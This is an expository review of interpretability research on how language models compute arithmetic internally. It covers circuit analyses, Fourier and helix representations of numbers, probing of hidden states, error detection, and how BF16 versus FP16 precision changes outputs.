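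*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) keeps the exponential and rearranges the calculation instead. Standard software computes the right answer's gradient as 1/(1 + e^(−m)) − 1, which rounds to zero when m is large. The equivalent expression −e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m)) stays accurate until e^(−m) itself is too small for the format, at m ≈ 88 in FP32.

The rearrangement also removed sudden jumps in the loss that researchers had seen for years in such experiments. After a collapse, the right answer's gradient is zero, but the wrong answers still have gradients. Adam, a common training algorithm, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. If the right answer's gradient becomes nonzero again after a period at zero, Adam divides it by a very small number and takes a huge step. On the task a² + b² modulo 97, one such jump cut test accuracy from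 61% to 23%. The corrected version had no jump at that point and reached 85%.

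## Arithmetic circuits in large language models

Researchers could analyze the modular-addition network completely because it has one layer and one task. In a language model with billions of weights, they instead look for a circuit, meaning the attention heads, MLP layers or neurons that produce the answer to one kind of question. Several teams have studied ordinary addition this way. In each account, the model gathers partial information about the answer, some of it rough, until only one number fits. The accounts differ on what form this information takes and which components compute it.

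### How a circuit study works

Researchers usually start with activation patching. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, applied it to four models, mainly Meta's Llama 3 8B. They took a prompt such as "226 − 68 =", whose answer is 158, and a second prompt such as "21 + 17 =", whose answer is 38. They saved every component's output on the second prompt. Then they ran the first prompt and swapped in the saved output of a single component. If the probability of 158 fell and that of 38 rose, the component had helped to produce the answer.

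Repeating this for every component led to the hypothesis that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the position of the "=" sign, where the MLP layers in the second half of the network turn them into an answer.

To test whether these components are enough, the researchers replaced the output of every other component with its average over many arithmetic prompts. This is a form of ablation, and another form sets the output to zero. The reduced model scored 0.96 on faithfulness, a measure on which the whole model scores 1 and a model with every component averaged out scores 0.

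A circuit can have high faithfulness and still give wrong answers, because Nikankin and colleagues based faithfulness on the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit. If the right answer has a logit of 24 and a wrong one has 25, that ratio is 0.96, yet greedy decoding picks the wrong answer. They also used only prompts that the full model answered correctly, so the circuit they found explains correct answers but may not explain mistakes.

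### Two paths to 95

The best-known example is Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), which examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, completes "36+59=". Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the team trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers with 30 million features. Only a few of these features are active at a time, and many have a recognisable meaning. The team then traced how the active features influenced one another to produce "95".

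Researchers found that the model adds two numbers along two main paths. One uses the numbers' approximate sizes, so features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. The other uses their last digits, so features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5.

Together the paths can determine the answer because numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so a range of fewer than ten consecutive whole numbers contains at most one of them.

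| Rough range for the sum | Numbers in it that end in 5 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 88 to 96 | 95 | The right answer is the only candidate |
| 84 to 100 | 85, 95 | Two candidates remain |
| 78 to 86 | 85 | The answer is wrong by exactly ten |
| 86 to 94 | none | No candidate fits both paths |

The real features have less sharp boundaries. If the rough path simply gives more weight to numbers closer to its estimate, the model outputs the number ending in 5 nearest that estimate. This is correct whenever the estimate is off by less than 5, and an estimate of 92 is off by 3. Without the last digit, the estimate would have to be within 0.5 of the true sum, a margin ten times smaller.

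The tens digits alone would be too rough, because a number in the thirties plus a number in the fifties can be anything from 80 to 98, which includes both 85 and 95. The rough path also needs some information about the last digits, and this information serves the same purpose as the carry in written addition.

The last-digit path needs an intermediate step. Suppose a single unit scores each of the two numbers and switches on when the scores add up to more than a threshold. To detect a sum of 5, it would have to switch on for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But the scores for those two problems have the same total as the scores for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the unit must also switch on for at least one of these, even though they sum to 4 and 6. The model instead uses what Lindsey and colleagues call lookup-table features. One detects the combination of a 6 and a 9, and a later feature for "ends in 5" can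 collect the outputs of several such features.

These findings describe the substitute, so the researchers checked them on the original model. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, Claude answered 98, and when they suppressed those for the final 9, it answered 91. The tens digit stayed the same, as it should if the paths are separate, though the new last digits are harder to explain. The same lookup feature was also active when the model had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Counting from 1959 gives 36 + 1959 = 1995. Replacing the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

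When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They found no such procedure in the features they traced. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do them by a separate process. Its explanation is therefore poor evidence of how it computed the sum.

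The team reports that the method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It takes the original model's attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain how the model locates the numbers it has to add.

### The answer as a sum of waves

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues had already described a similar combination in an older model, GPT-2 XL. They fine-tuned it on sums of two numbers up to 260 until it got 99.74% of new problems right. They then applied the output matrix to the hidden state after each layer to see which answer the model would give if it stopped there. Between layers 20 and 30, the answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one.

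Each layer adds something to the logit of every possible answer from 0 to 520. Zhou and colleagues decomposed these contributions into waves. A wave with period 2 raises either all the even numbers or all the odd ones, and a wave with period 10 favours numbers with a particular last digit. A wave with period 520 rises and falls only once, so it favours a broad range of numbers. For 15 + 93, the sum of the five strongest waves was already highest at 108.

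The researchers tested the role of these waves by filtering them out of the layers' outputs. The short waves are those with a period of about 10 or less.

| Layers filtered | Accuracy without long waves | Accuracy without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.12% | 78.36% |
| MLP | 35.89% | 98.10% |
| Both | 5.94% | 27.08% |

Without long waves in the MLP layers, the answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but still had the right last digit. Without short waves in the attention layers, they were off by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLP layers mainly estimate the size of the answer and the attention layers mainly determine its remainders.

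The roles of the attention and MLP layers overlap. Removing short waves from the attention layers alone lowers accuracy by 21 percentage points, and removing them from the MLP layers alone lowers it by less than 2, but removing them from both lowers it by 73. The MLP layers must therefore contain enough short-wave information to make up for much of what the attention layers lose.

Mistakes by models without this fine-tuning are consistent with the same explanation. The error was a multiple of ten in 93% of wrong answers from GPT-J and 73% from Phi-2, two open models, and in 100% of those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A model that got the last digit right but the range wrong would make such errors. But forgetting a carry in ordinary written addition can also cause them, for example by turning 95 into 85, so the outputs alone can't show which method a model uses.

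Most of the short waves come from pre-training on ordinary text. GPT-2 XL trained from scratch on sums alone showed no sign of them, and its answers were often off by one. The much smaller GPT-2 Small reached only 54% accuracy when trained this way. It reached 100% when Zhou and colleagues gave it the number embeddings of a pre-trained model, which already contain waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

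### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how models represent the numbers they add. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which solved 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%, respectively, of all sums of two numbers below 100. They describe the representation of a number *a* using nine quantities: *a* itself, and its cosine and sine at periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A straight line combined with one circle gives a helix, and they also use the term for this version with four circles.

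They tested the description by patching. They gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the hidden state at that number with the helix for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's logit by 7.21 on average. The real hidden state for the right number raised it by 8.34, so the helix reproduced 86% of the effect. An approximation that used the nine directions in which the hidden states vary most raised it by 6.13.

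The helix did less well on some other tasks. For multiplying by 1.5, it reproduced 66% of the effect, less than the general nine-direction approximation. The hidden state must therefore contain structure that multiplication uses and the helix does not capture.

The geometry also suggests why models tend to miss by multiples of ten. If all four circles had a radius of 1, consecutive numbers would be about 2.4 apart, mostly because they lie on opposite sides of the period-2 circle. Numbers that differ by ten coincide on three of the circles and are only 0.62 apart on the fourth. An error in the hidden state would therefore turn 95 into 85 or 105 more easily than into 94 or 96. (The contrast is weaker in practice, because in GPT-J the circles with longer periods are larger and the straight line also separates the numbers.)

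According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, attention heads in layers 9 to 14 of GPT-J bring the two helices together at the "=" sign, MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark identify this process with the clock algorithm from modular addition. The evidence for a helix of the sum is strong, because at some layers the helix describes the hidden state better than a general approximation with 27 directions. But the pizza algorithm or a set of lookup features could produce the same helix, so a good fit doesn't show how the layers compute it.

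### Many narrow rules

Nikankin and colleagues studied single neurons and reached a different conclusion. In the second half of Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness. Many of these neurons followed simple rules. For instance, one neuron in layer 24 is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) lists the other kinds of rule, including remainders, digit patterns and cases where both numbers are the same.

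The model combines several rules to reach an answer. For 226 − 68, neurons for results between 150 and 180 and for results ending in 8 would together leave 158, 168 and 178. Another neuron for results between 140 and 165 would leave only 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and argue that it is neither a proper algorithm nor memorisation of whole sums.

Ninety-one percent of the most important neurons matched at least one rule, and the other 9% matched none. A neuron counted as matching a rule if the prompts that activate it most and the prompts that the rule picks out had an overlap of more than 0.6. A matched neuron may therefore also respond to prompts outside its rule.

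The heuristics and the waves are partly two descriptions of the same thing. A neuron that responds to results with a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 is a heuristic, and because its activity repeats every five numbers, Fourier analysis shows it as a short wave. Neurons that respond to broad ranges appear as long waves. Other heuristics, such as one that responds to two identical numbers, can't be described simply as a wave in the sum.

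The accounts predict different patterns of mistakes. A clock works the same way for every pair of numbers, so its mistakes should depend mainly on how close the competing answers are. With a bag of heuristics, mistakes should also cluster on problems that match too few rules. *Close enough?* (2026) describes a further possibility from work by Baeumel and colleagues, who found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that process a three-digit number as a single token.

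### An addition module in Llama

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the most detailed account so far. When asked a question such as "What month is six months after August?", Llama 3.1 8B computes 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle and could find the answer by moving six steps around it, as the small modular-addition networks do.

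The researchers located the addition by searching for the part of the hidden state that holds each quantity. If a part holds the starting month, swapping it between two prompts should change the answer to match. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting month worked nearly every time. Just after it, the success rate fell by about 80 percentage points, and swapping the resulting month now worked. The pattern was similar for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

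They then transplanted the model's state from one task to another. Transplanting the state for "six months after August" into an ordinary addition prompt made the model output 14. Results of 3 and 15 remained distinct, although both correspond to March. Transplanting the state for a sum into a month prompt made the model output the corresponding month.

This experiment also showed that Llama often computes the correct sum even when its answer is wrong. For example, it gets "twenty months after October" wrong, although 10 + 20 = 30, which corresponds to June. For month questions that Llama got wrong, 63% of the transplants into an addition prompt still produced the correct sum. Many of its mistakes must therefore arise when it converts the sum back into a month.

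The addition depends heavily on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP in layer 18. Each belongs to a group with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and each group computes the sum's position on its own circle, which corresponds to the remainder when the sum is divided by the period. For 6 + 8, the remainders are 0 at period 2, 4 at period 5 and 4 at period 10. Setting the 28 neurons to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that layer to zero cut it only to 86%. All other layers kept working in both tests, and the 28 neurons can't add without earlier layers to supply the numbers and later ones to convert the positions on the circles into a token.

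The short periods distinguish neighbouring sums, much as the extra frequencies do in the modular-addition network. When Feucht and colleagues removed only the two neurons with period 2, probability moved from the right answer to the adjacent numbers.

None of the circles can distinguish 14 from 114, because all six periods divide 100 evenly. The transplants that should have produced 14 also raised the probability of 114, sometimes making it the most likely output. According to the researchers, the circles don't track the hundreds digit because the model never needs it for months, weekdays or hours.

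Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a shorter account of the same work, describes the evidence as compelling but incomplete. The researchers could change the model's answer by setting the positions on the circles directly, but only if they made the circles ten times larger than usual. If the circles alone determined the answer, later layers would have followed the altered circles at their normal size, so something else in the hidden state must also influence it.

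MLP neurons produce Llama's short-period circles, whereas attention layers contributed most of the short waves in GPT-2 XL. Both findings may be correct. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that all the language models it examined have wave structure, but that whether a simple linear classifier can use this structure to separate the remainders depends on the training data, architecture, tokenizer and optimizer. In models trained from scratch on sums that fit into one token, the choice of optimizer could change which representation emerged.

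### Counting towards the end of a line

Anthropic's October 2025 study of line breaks found a similar use of rough quantities outside arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Haiku can predict where the next line break belongs in text with a fixed line width. To do this, it has to track the number of characters in the line, although it receives tokens rather than characters.

The model stores this count in features that each respond to a range of values, with wider ranges for higher counts. Together, the features trace a curve through a few dimensions of the hidden state. Attention heads compare the position on this curve with the width of earlier lines. Each head responds most strongly at a different distance from the end of the line, so several heads together estimate the remaining space more precisely than one alone. The model then compares this space with the length of the next word.

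The decision has only two outcomes, so the count can be off by several characters without changing which one is chosen. A one-character error matters only if the next word just fits or is just too long.

### Noise or an undiscovered mechanism

None of these accounts fully explains the models' behavior, and the unexplained part could be random variation or computation that nobody has identified yet. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that it is random variation. They tested Qwen3-4B, a newer model that writes numbers one digit at a time, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. Most of its mistakes were digits that were off by one, as if the carry had been wrong.

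Wen and colleagues base their explanation on a quantity they call the carry potential. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the ones digits to 11, so the potential for the hundreds digit is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1. They propose that the model estimates this potential with a random error and then rounds down. Mistakes should therefore be common when the potential is close to a whole number and rare in between.

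The measured error rates followed this pattern, and the best fit, with a standard deviation of about 0.05, explained 80% of the variation in the rate of off-by-one errors. With errors of that size, the model gets the carry wrong 42% of the time when the potential is 0.01 from a whole number, 2% of the time when it is 0.1 away, and practically never when it is halfway between two whole numbers.

A further test supports the focus on carries. Wen and colleagues recalculated the digits from two quantities read out of the hidden state, the carry and the sum of the digits in the current column, and got 86.7% of the digits right. Accuracy rose to 96.0% when they supplied the true carry, but only to 90.5% when they supplied the true column sum.

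"Noise" may be the wrong word for the error in the carry, because with greedy decoding and bitwise reproducible software, the model makes the same mistake every time it is given the same sum. The error therefore depends on the digits in a way that the formula leaves out. Ordinary rounding errors seem too small to be the cause. Storing a potential between 1 and 2 in BF16 changes it by at most 0.004, although the model might not store it as a single number.

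A systematic shortcut could produce an error of the same size. Suppose the model uses the neighbouring column exactly but replaces all columns further to the right with their average. The sum of three random digits has a standard deviation of about 5. Two columns away, that sum counts for a hundredth as much, so the error has a standard deviation of about 0.05. The match with the fitted value may be a coincidence, but Wen and colleagues cite earlier work by Baeumel and colleagues which found that models look only a short way ahead for carries. Comparing sums with the same carry potential but different digits two columns away could distinguish the two explanations, since only a shortcut would fail on particular digits.

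Some of what the Goodfire account leaves unexplained seems to come from parts of the mechanism it doesn't include. The drop from 95% to 86% came mostly from sums of two large numbers, and random noise would not be concentrated there. Feucht and colleagues suspect that they left some neurons with long periods out of their selection.

The 14% of the patching effect that the helix fails to reproduce could come from small irregularities or from further structure, and the multiplication result makes further structure more likely. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran their patching experiments only on sums that the models got right, so the experiments can't show whether a distorted helix, a missing rule or a fault in a later layer causes GPT-J to get about one sum in five wrong.

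## Reading numbers out of hidden states

Some researchers measure which numbers a model's hidden state contains at each layer, and how precisely, rather than looking for the parts of the model (circuits) that compute an answer. They mainly use trained probes, which tend to err by finding numbers the model has not computed, and early decoding, which tends to err by missing numbers that are there.

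### Probes and early decoding

To train a probe, researchers run the transformer on many prompts and save the hidden state at a chosen layer and token position. They label each saved vector with the number they want to read, such as the sum, and fit a small model, the probe, to predict the label. They then test the probe on vectors that weren't in its training data. A probe succeeds only if the number is in the state, but it can fail even when the number is there, because its formula can't express the way the number is stored or because it had too few training examples.

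Early decoding, also called the logit lens, applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate hidden state, so it needs no training. Zhou and colleagues used it on GPT-2 XL. It works only if the intermediate layer represents numbers in the same way as the last layer. A variant called the tuned lens trains a correction for each layer to account for differences from the last layer.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, used early decoding to compare GPT-NeoX-20B, which is good at simple arithmetic, with GPT-2 XL, which is bad at it without special training. In GPT-NeoX, the correct answer to sums below 100 became the top prediction around layers 32 to 34 of 44. For larger sums, the correct answer began to rise in the predictions around layers 35 to 40, and the top prediction settled on a number only in the last layer. Decoding after an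 attention step often gave one of the numbers to be added, while decoding after an MLP step never did. The researchers conclude that attention brings in these numbers and the MLPs combine them. They found no such split between attention and MLPs in GPT-2 XL, but the models also differ in size and training, so the comparison can't show that the split causes good arithmetic.

When early decoding first reveals a sum in a late layer, the hidden state may already have contained it in earlier layers. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) shows how much such methods can miss. Llama 3.2 1B splits long numbers into groups of up to three digits, with one token per group. A suitable probe recovered the second-to-last group from the hidden state at the last group with 99% accuracy. The tuned lens, an early-decoding method, was only about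 50% accurate for groups up to two tokens back and found none further back. The probe's accuracy was close to zero five groups back.

### Digits or whole values

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2025) starts from the mistakes models make. The sum 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, and a model that gets it wrong is more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 831 or 834. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. When it had to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit, it was wrong 6% of the time if they differed in the units, 3% in the tens and 8% in the hundreds, so a larger difference did not reliably make the task easier.

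Levy and Geva tested whether models store numbers digit by digit by giving Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B the numbers from 1 to 2,000. They trained probes on 1,800 of the numbers and tested them on the other 200. Each probe maps the hidden state to a point on a plane and reads a value from the point's angle, as one would read the hand of a clock. A number counts as recovered only if all its digits are right.

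| What the probes read | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| The whole number, from one circle | below 1% | below 1% |
| Base-10 digits, one circle each | 91% | 92% |
| Base-5 digits, one circle each | 67% | 72% |
| Base-2 digits, one circle each | 16% | 13% |

Much of the gap between the first two rows follows from the shape of the probe. Ten digits on a circle are 36° apart, so the angle can be off by almost 18° before the probe reads the wrong digit. On a circle with 2,000 numbers, neighbours are 0.18° apart and the tolerance is 0.09°. An error of 5° in every angle would leave all the digits right but shift the whole number by about 28. (The score for base 2 is low partly because 11 digits have to be right at once, which happens only about 17% of the time if each is right 85% of the time.)

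The digits together determine the number, so the base-10 probes recovered whole values more than 90% of the time, but reading the value from a single angle failed.

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, recovered whole values directly, with near-perfect accuracy in most of the models they tested. Their probe gives every candidate number n a score,

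score(n) = Σ c_j · w_j(n),

and picks the highest. Each c_j is a quantity that the probe computes from the model's vector, and each w_j is a pattern built from sine and cosine waves. As in the modular-addition network, several imprecise waves together single out one number. A straight-line probe has to place all 1,000 numbers along one direction with an error below one half, and it did worse.

The waves also let the probe handle numbers missing from its training data. A classifier with separate weights for each number can't recognise 42 without training on it, but the wave formula still gives w_j(42).

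These probes read the input embeddings, the vectors the model starts with, not the hidden states that Levy and Geva used. An embedding always identifies its number, since each token has its own vector. The new finding is that the vectors follow a regular pattern, so a probe trained on some numbers can decode the others. The wave probe did poorly on OLMo 2 32B, yet that model got only 0.05% of additions wrong, so it must represent numbers well enough in some other way.

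Štefánik and colleagues then applied wave probes to the hidden states for numbers in ordinary text, such as recipes and medical records. In six models, accuracy on unseen numbers was above 90% at most layers and lowest at the first and last. Probes trained on ordinary text also worked on arithmetic prompts, but those trained on arithmetic prompts did not work on ordinary text.

Both groups therefore find that the state determines the number, and they differ mainly over how to describe the format. The scattered errors don't show which description is right, because Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix would also produce errors that are multiples of ten.

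### The right value inside, the wrong answer outside

If a probe can read the correct result when the model gives a wrong one, the model may have computed the answer and then failed to output it. In three-digit addition, Sun and colleagues' probes recovered the first digit of the true sum in many problems that Gemma 2 got wrong. Gemma got only 3,329 of about 320,000 additions wrong, and the hundreds digit was wrong in all but one of these.

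The researchers also trained a probe to predict the digit that the model was about to write. When the two probes disagree, the model is probably making a mistake. Error detectors based on this idea, or trained directly to spot mistakes, were right more than 90% of the time, and some approached 95%. They were still about 85% accurate on the addition steps of GSM8K word problems written in a fixed format. On free-form solutions, the best detector reached 72%.

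These scores come from test sets in which about half the answers were wrong, while Gemma normally gets about 1% of such additions wrong. In 10,000 ordinary additions, a detector that catches 95% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct answers would flag about 99 errors and 495 correct answers.

Flagging wrong steps also did little to help the model correct them. The detector flagged 200 of 685 GSM8K steps, of which 178 were wrong and 22 were correct. When Sun and colleagues asked the model to redo the flagged steps, the best prompt fixed only 11.8% of the wrong ones but left all 22 correct ones unchanged.

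Štefánik and colleagues looked for correct results at every layer of Llama 3.2 3B.

| | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer is correct | 99.8% | 90.4% | 5.9% |
| Wrong answers for which a probe at some layer gives the correct result | 56.8% | 26.3% | 94.4% |
| Correct answers for which no layer's probe gives the correct result | 0.03% | 26.1% | 5.9% |

The middle row is a generous measure because one correct reading at any layer is enough. For multiplication, the last row shows that the probes also miss about a quarter of the results that the model must have had. The division figures are the hardest to interpret, because either the model can divide but almost never outputs the result, or the probes do part of the division themselves.

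### Is the probe doing the arithmetic?

A hidden state that contains both operands determines their sum, whether or not the model has added them. A sufficiently powerful probe could read the operands and do the addition itself. *Arithmetic Without Numbers*, an informal project write-up, describes an extreme version of this, in which a set of probes read the operation and the two operands from a Llama model's hidden states and passed them to an ordinary calculator. This gave the correct least common multiple 98% of the time, compared with about 1% for the model alone. Because the calculator did the arithmetic, the correct answers were not evidence that the model had computed them.

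Sun and colleagues tested this objection by comparing layers. At layer 5, probes could already read each digit of the operands with 88% to 100% accuracy, but probes for the sum became accurate only much later. If the sum probes were adding the operands themselves, they should have succeeded as soon as the operands were readable, so they probably did not do the whole addition. They may still have done the last part, because later layers could hold partial results that are easier to combine, such as column sums and a rough estimate of the carry. This is consistent with the researchers' own interpretation that probes clean up noisy partial information.

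Testing a probe on numbers absent from its training rules out a memorised table, but the probe could still have learned to add. Control tasks also test for memorisation, by measuring how well a probe does when there is nothing meaningful to find. When Kadlčík and colleagues shuffled the embeddings so that each number had another number's vector, their probes' accuracy fell to zero. A stricter control for sums would be to train the same probe on a quantity the model doesn't need to compute, such as a + 2b. If the probe did equally well, that would suggest it was computing the sums itself rather than reading them from the hidden states.

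Factual questions avoid this problem, because nobody can calculate the author of a book from its title. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models with seven to nine billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. They sampled up to 1,000 different answers per question and added the correct one if it was missing. They then compared how often different scoring methods ranked a correct answer above a wrong one. Some methods used the model's output probabilities. Another used a linear classifier, trained on other facts, that read the hidden state for a question and a proposed answer.

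The classifier scored on average 40% higher than the best output-based method, with gains of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 7.2% of questions, the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one. This is good evidence that models can hold information they don't express. But the classifier is given the correct answer among the candidates, and recognising an answer is easier than producing it. Asking the model whether a proposed answer was true also worked better than relying on how likely the model was to generate it.

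Researchers can also change what the probe reads and see whether the model's output changes to match. In prompts such as "375 + 0 =", Levy and Geva moved the tens digit to the opposite point on its circle, which should add 5 to the digit (modulo 10) and turn 375 into 325. The model gave the exact intended number in 10% of cases for the tens digit and 15% for the other two digits, and about half of all results came close. A similar change based on a probe that places numbers along a straight line worked less than 1% of the time. The circles therefore affect the output, but the low rate of exact results suggests that the model also stores the number in other ways or has already copied it elsewhere.

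Kadlčík and colleagues took four numbers that their probe misread in Llama 3 1B and changed their embeddings to fit the wave pattern. The model's error rate on additions involving these numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. For hidden sums, the transplants by Feucht and colleagues are stronger evidence than any trained probe, because in most cases Llama's own later layers turned the transplanted state into the correct sum.

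### Where the answer goes wrong

Some errors arise because the model has to write the leading digit first. In 147 + 255, the hundreds digits add up to 3 and the tens digits to 9, so the answer starts with 4 only because 7 + 5 in the units produces a carry that passes through the tens. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that models use only the next column to predict the carry. That column is enough unless its digits add up to 9, in which case the model has to guess.

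Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B write one digit per token, and both made most of their mistakes in the hundreds digit when the tens digits added up to 9. When the models wrote that digit, probes could read the answer's units digit from the hidden state less than 24% of the time, compared with about 10% by chance. In these cases the correct value was mostly not in the state. The models can work out the units digit later, but by then they have already written the hundreds digit.

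The proposal probably understates how much information the models use. Two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten, so guessing in those cases would give about 95% accuracy on the first digit. The proposal's figure is 97.4% because it treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally common. Mistral scored 94.6% without an example in the prompt and 97.5% with one, and Gemma scored 97.1% and 98.0%. Most of these scores are too high for guessing, so the models seem to get some information from the units. Adding more numbers makes the carry harder to predict. With four numbers, the carry into a column can be as large as 3, and looking one column ahead leaves it uncertain in about 30% of cases.

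Tokenisation changes where this difficulty arises. Llama 3 writes up to three digits as one token, so it needs all three at once, and probes could read all of them at that step. With longer numbers, a carry can still cross from one token to the next. In *Arithmetic Without Numbers*, a Llama model had to continue a sequence of consecutive numbers past 314582706999999. It got 18.75% of such cases right in the best setting, and its most common mistake was to repeat the last number.

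A layer can also overwrite a correct value. In division, Štefánik and colleagues found that the fifth layer of Llama 3.2 3B often destroyed a correct result that a probe could read one layer earlier. When they removed suspect layers one at a time, accuracy improved in four of six cases. Removing layer 4 raised multiplication accuracy from 90.4% to 92.9%. In division, removing a layer cut errors by 27% to 64%. Since division accuracy started at 5.9%, that would raise it to between 31% and 66%, a gain so large that the model must often have been able to divide already. But they caution that probes find very few correct results in the lower layers, which limits how widely the method applies.

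They also corrected wrong answers by pushing the hidden state in upper layers towards the wave pattern for the right number. Depending on the model and layer, this fixed up to 30% of errors in multiplication and up to 42% in division. Because the researchers supplied the right number, these corrections show that the remaining layers can turn a clean representation into the right token, but not that the model had found the number itself.

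## Experiments that disturb internal values

To find out how much error later layers tolerate, researchers disturb internal values and count how often the output changes. They switch the number format, shift the hidden state, compress the weights, or replace the hidden state with an approximate copy. These changes aren't aimed at a particular answer, unlike experiments that push the hidden state towards a known answer to test whether later layers can use a clean value.

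### One model in two formats

Du and colleagues ran six open models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters in both BF16 and FP16, using the same prompts, the same GPU and greedy decoding. On 100 GSM8K problems, with outputs limited to 256 tokens each, the BF16 and FP16 outputs differed in 49% of cases for Mistral-7B, 59% for TinyLlama, 82% for Qwen2.5-3B and 100% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. One changed token is usually enough to make the rest of the output diverge, because each version then continues from a different text.

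The two versions' hidden states diverge in every problem, including those where the texts match. At TinyLlama's first generated token, the distance between the states grew from 0.002 after the first layer to 0.93 after the last, which is about 1% of the state's length. Both versions still produced the same first token in all 100 problems.

To find out what distinguishes the problems where the two texts diverge, the researchers compared the step where the texts first differ with a random step from problems where they agree.

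| TinyLlama, BF16 against FP16 | Texts diverge | Texts agree |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the hidden states after the last layer | 1.02 | 1.14 |
| Average error along the direction that separates the top two tokens | 0.025 | 0.026 |
| Median margin | about 0.00001 | 5.9 |

The margins are small partly because the researchers chose steps where the token changed, and by the flip condition an error of this size can change the token only if the margin is small. The first two rows are more informative because they show that the errors at diverging steps were no larger than elsewhere and did not point more strongly towards the runner-up. However, all the errors in this experiment were of similar size, so we can't infer from it what much larger ones would do.

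Du and colleagues then tried to locate the change. In 34 of TinyLlama's 59 diverging problems, the BF16 and FP16 versions still chose different tokens when each processed the text so far in a single fresh pass. For these problems, they ran the BF16 version but replaced its hidden state after one layer with the FP16 version's. If errors from the earlier layers caused the disagreement, the BF16 version should now choose the same token as the FP16 version.

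When Du and colleagues replaced the state after any one of the first 21 layers, the token changed in only about 36% of cases. The rate rose to 65% when they replaced the state after the last layer, and to 71% after the final normalisation. They conclude that the disagreement arises at the end of the network. But even replacing the embeddings, before any layer has run, changed the token in 29% of cases. When two tokens are practically tied, almost any small change can decide between them, so a changed token is weak evidence that the replaced part caused the disagreement.

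Early decoding at the second-to-last layer showed that the leading token was already the final one in 90% of the problems where the texts agreed, but in only 39% of those where they diverged. The two versions nearly always had the same leading token at that layer. The texts therefore diverged mostly at steps where the model had not settled on a token in either format before the last layer.

### Recomputing the output layer

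The researchers apply their repair only when the margin is below 0.001. In that case, each version keeps its 16-bit hidden state and repeats the output multiplication in FP32. The table shows how often the two versions produced identical texts on GSM8K.

| Model | Without the repair | With the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 51% | 59% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 41% | 63% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 34% | 44% |
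| Llama-3.2-3B | 31% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0% | 0% |

The repair probably works by breaking ties. Two different BF16 logits above 0.25 are always more than 0.001 apart, and so are two different FP16 logits above 2, so a margin below 0.001 is almost always an exact tie. FP32 restores the small difference that rounding removed, and since the two hidden states are nearly equal, both versions usually rank the same token first. For TinyLlama, the repair was applied in 30 of the 59 diverging problems and made the texts identical in 22 of those. The other 29 diverged at steps with a larger margin, where the repair does not apply.

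Exact ties are common in other models too. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Almeida Felicio, 2026) examined 19 open models in BF16 on several sets of texts. Typically, about 1.2% of steps had a tie for first place, close to the 0.7% to 1.4% of steps at which Du and colleagues' repair switches on.

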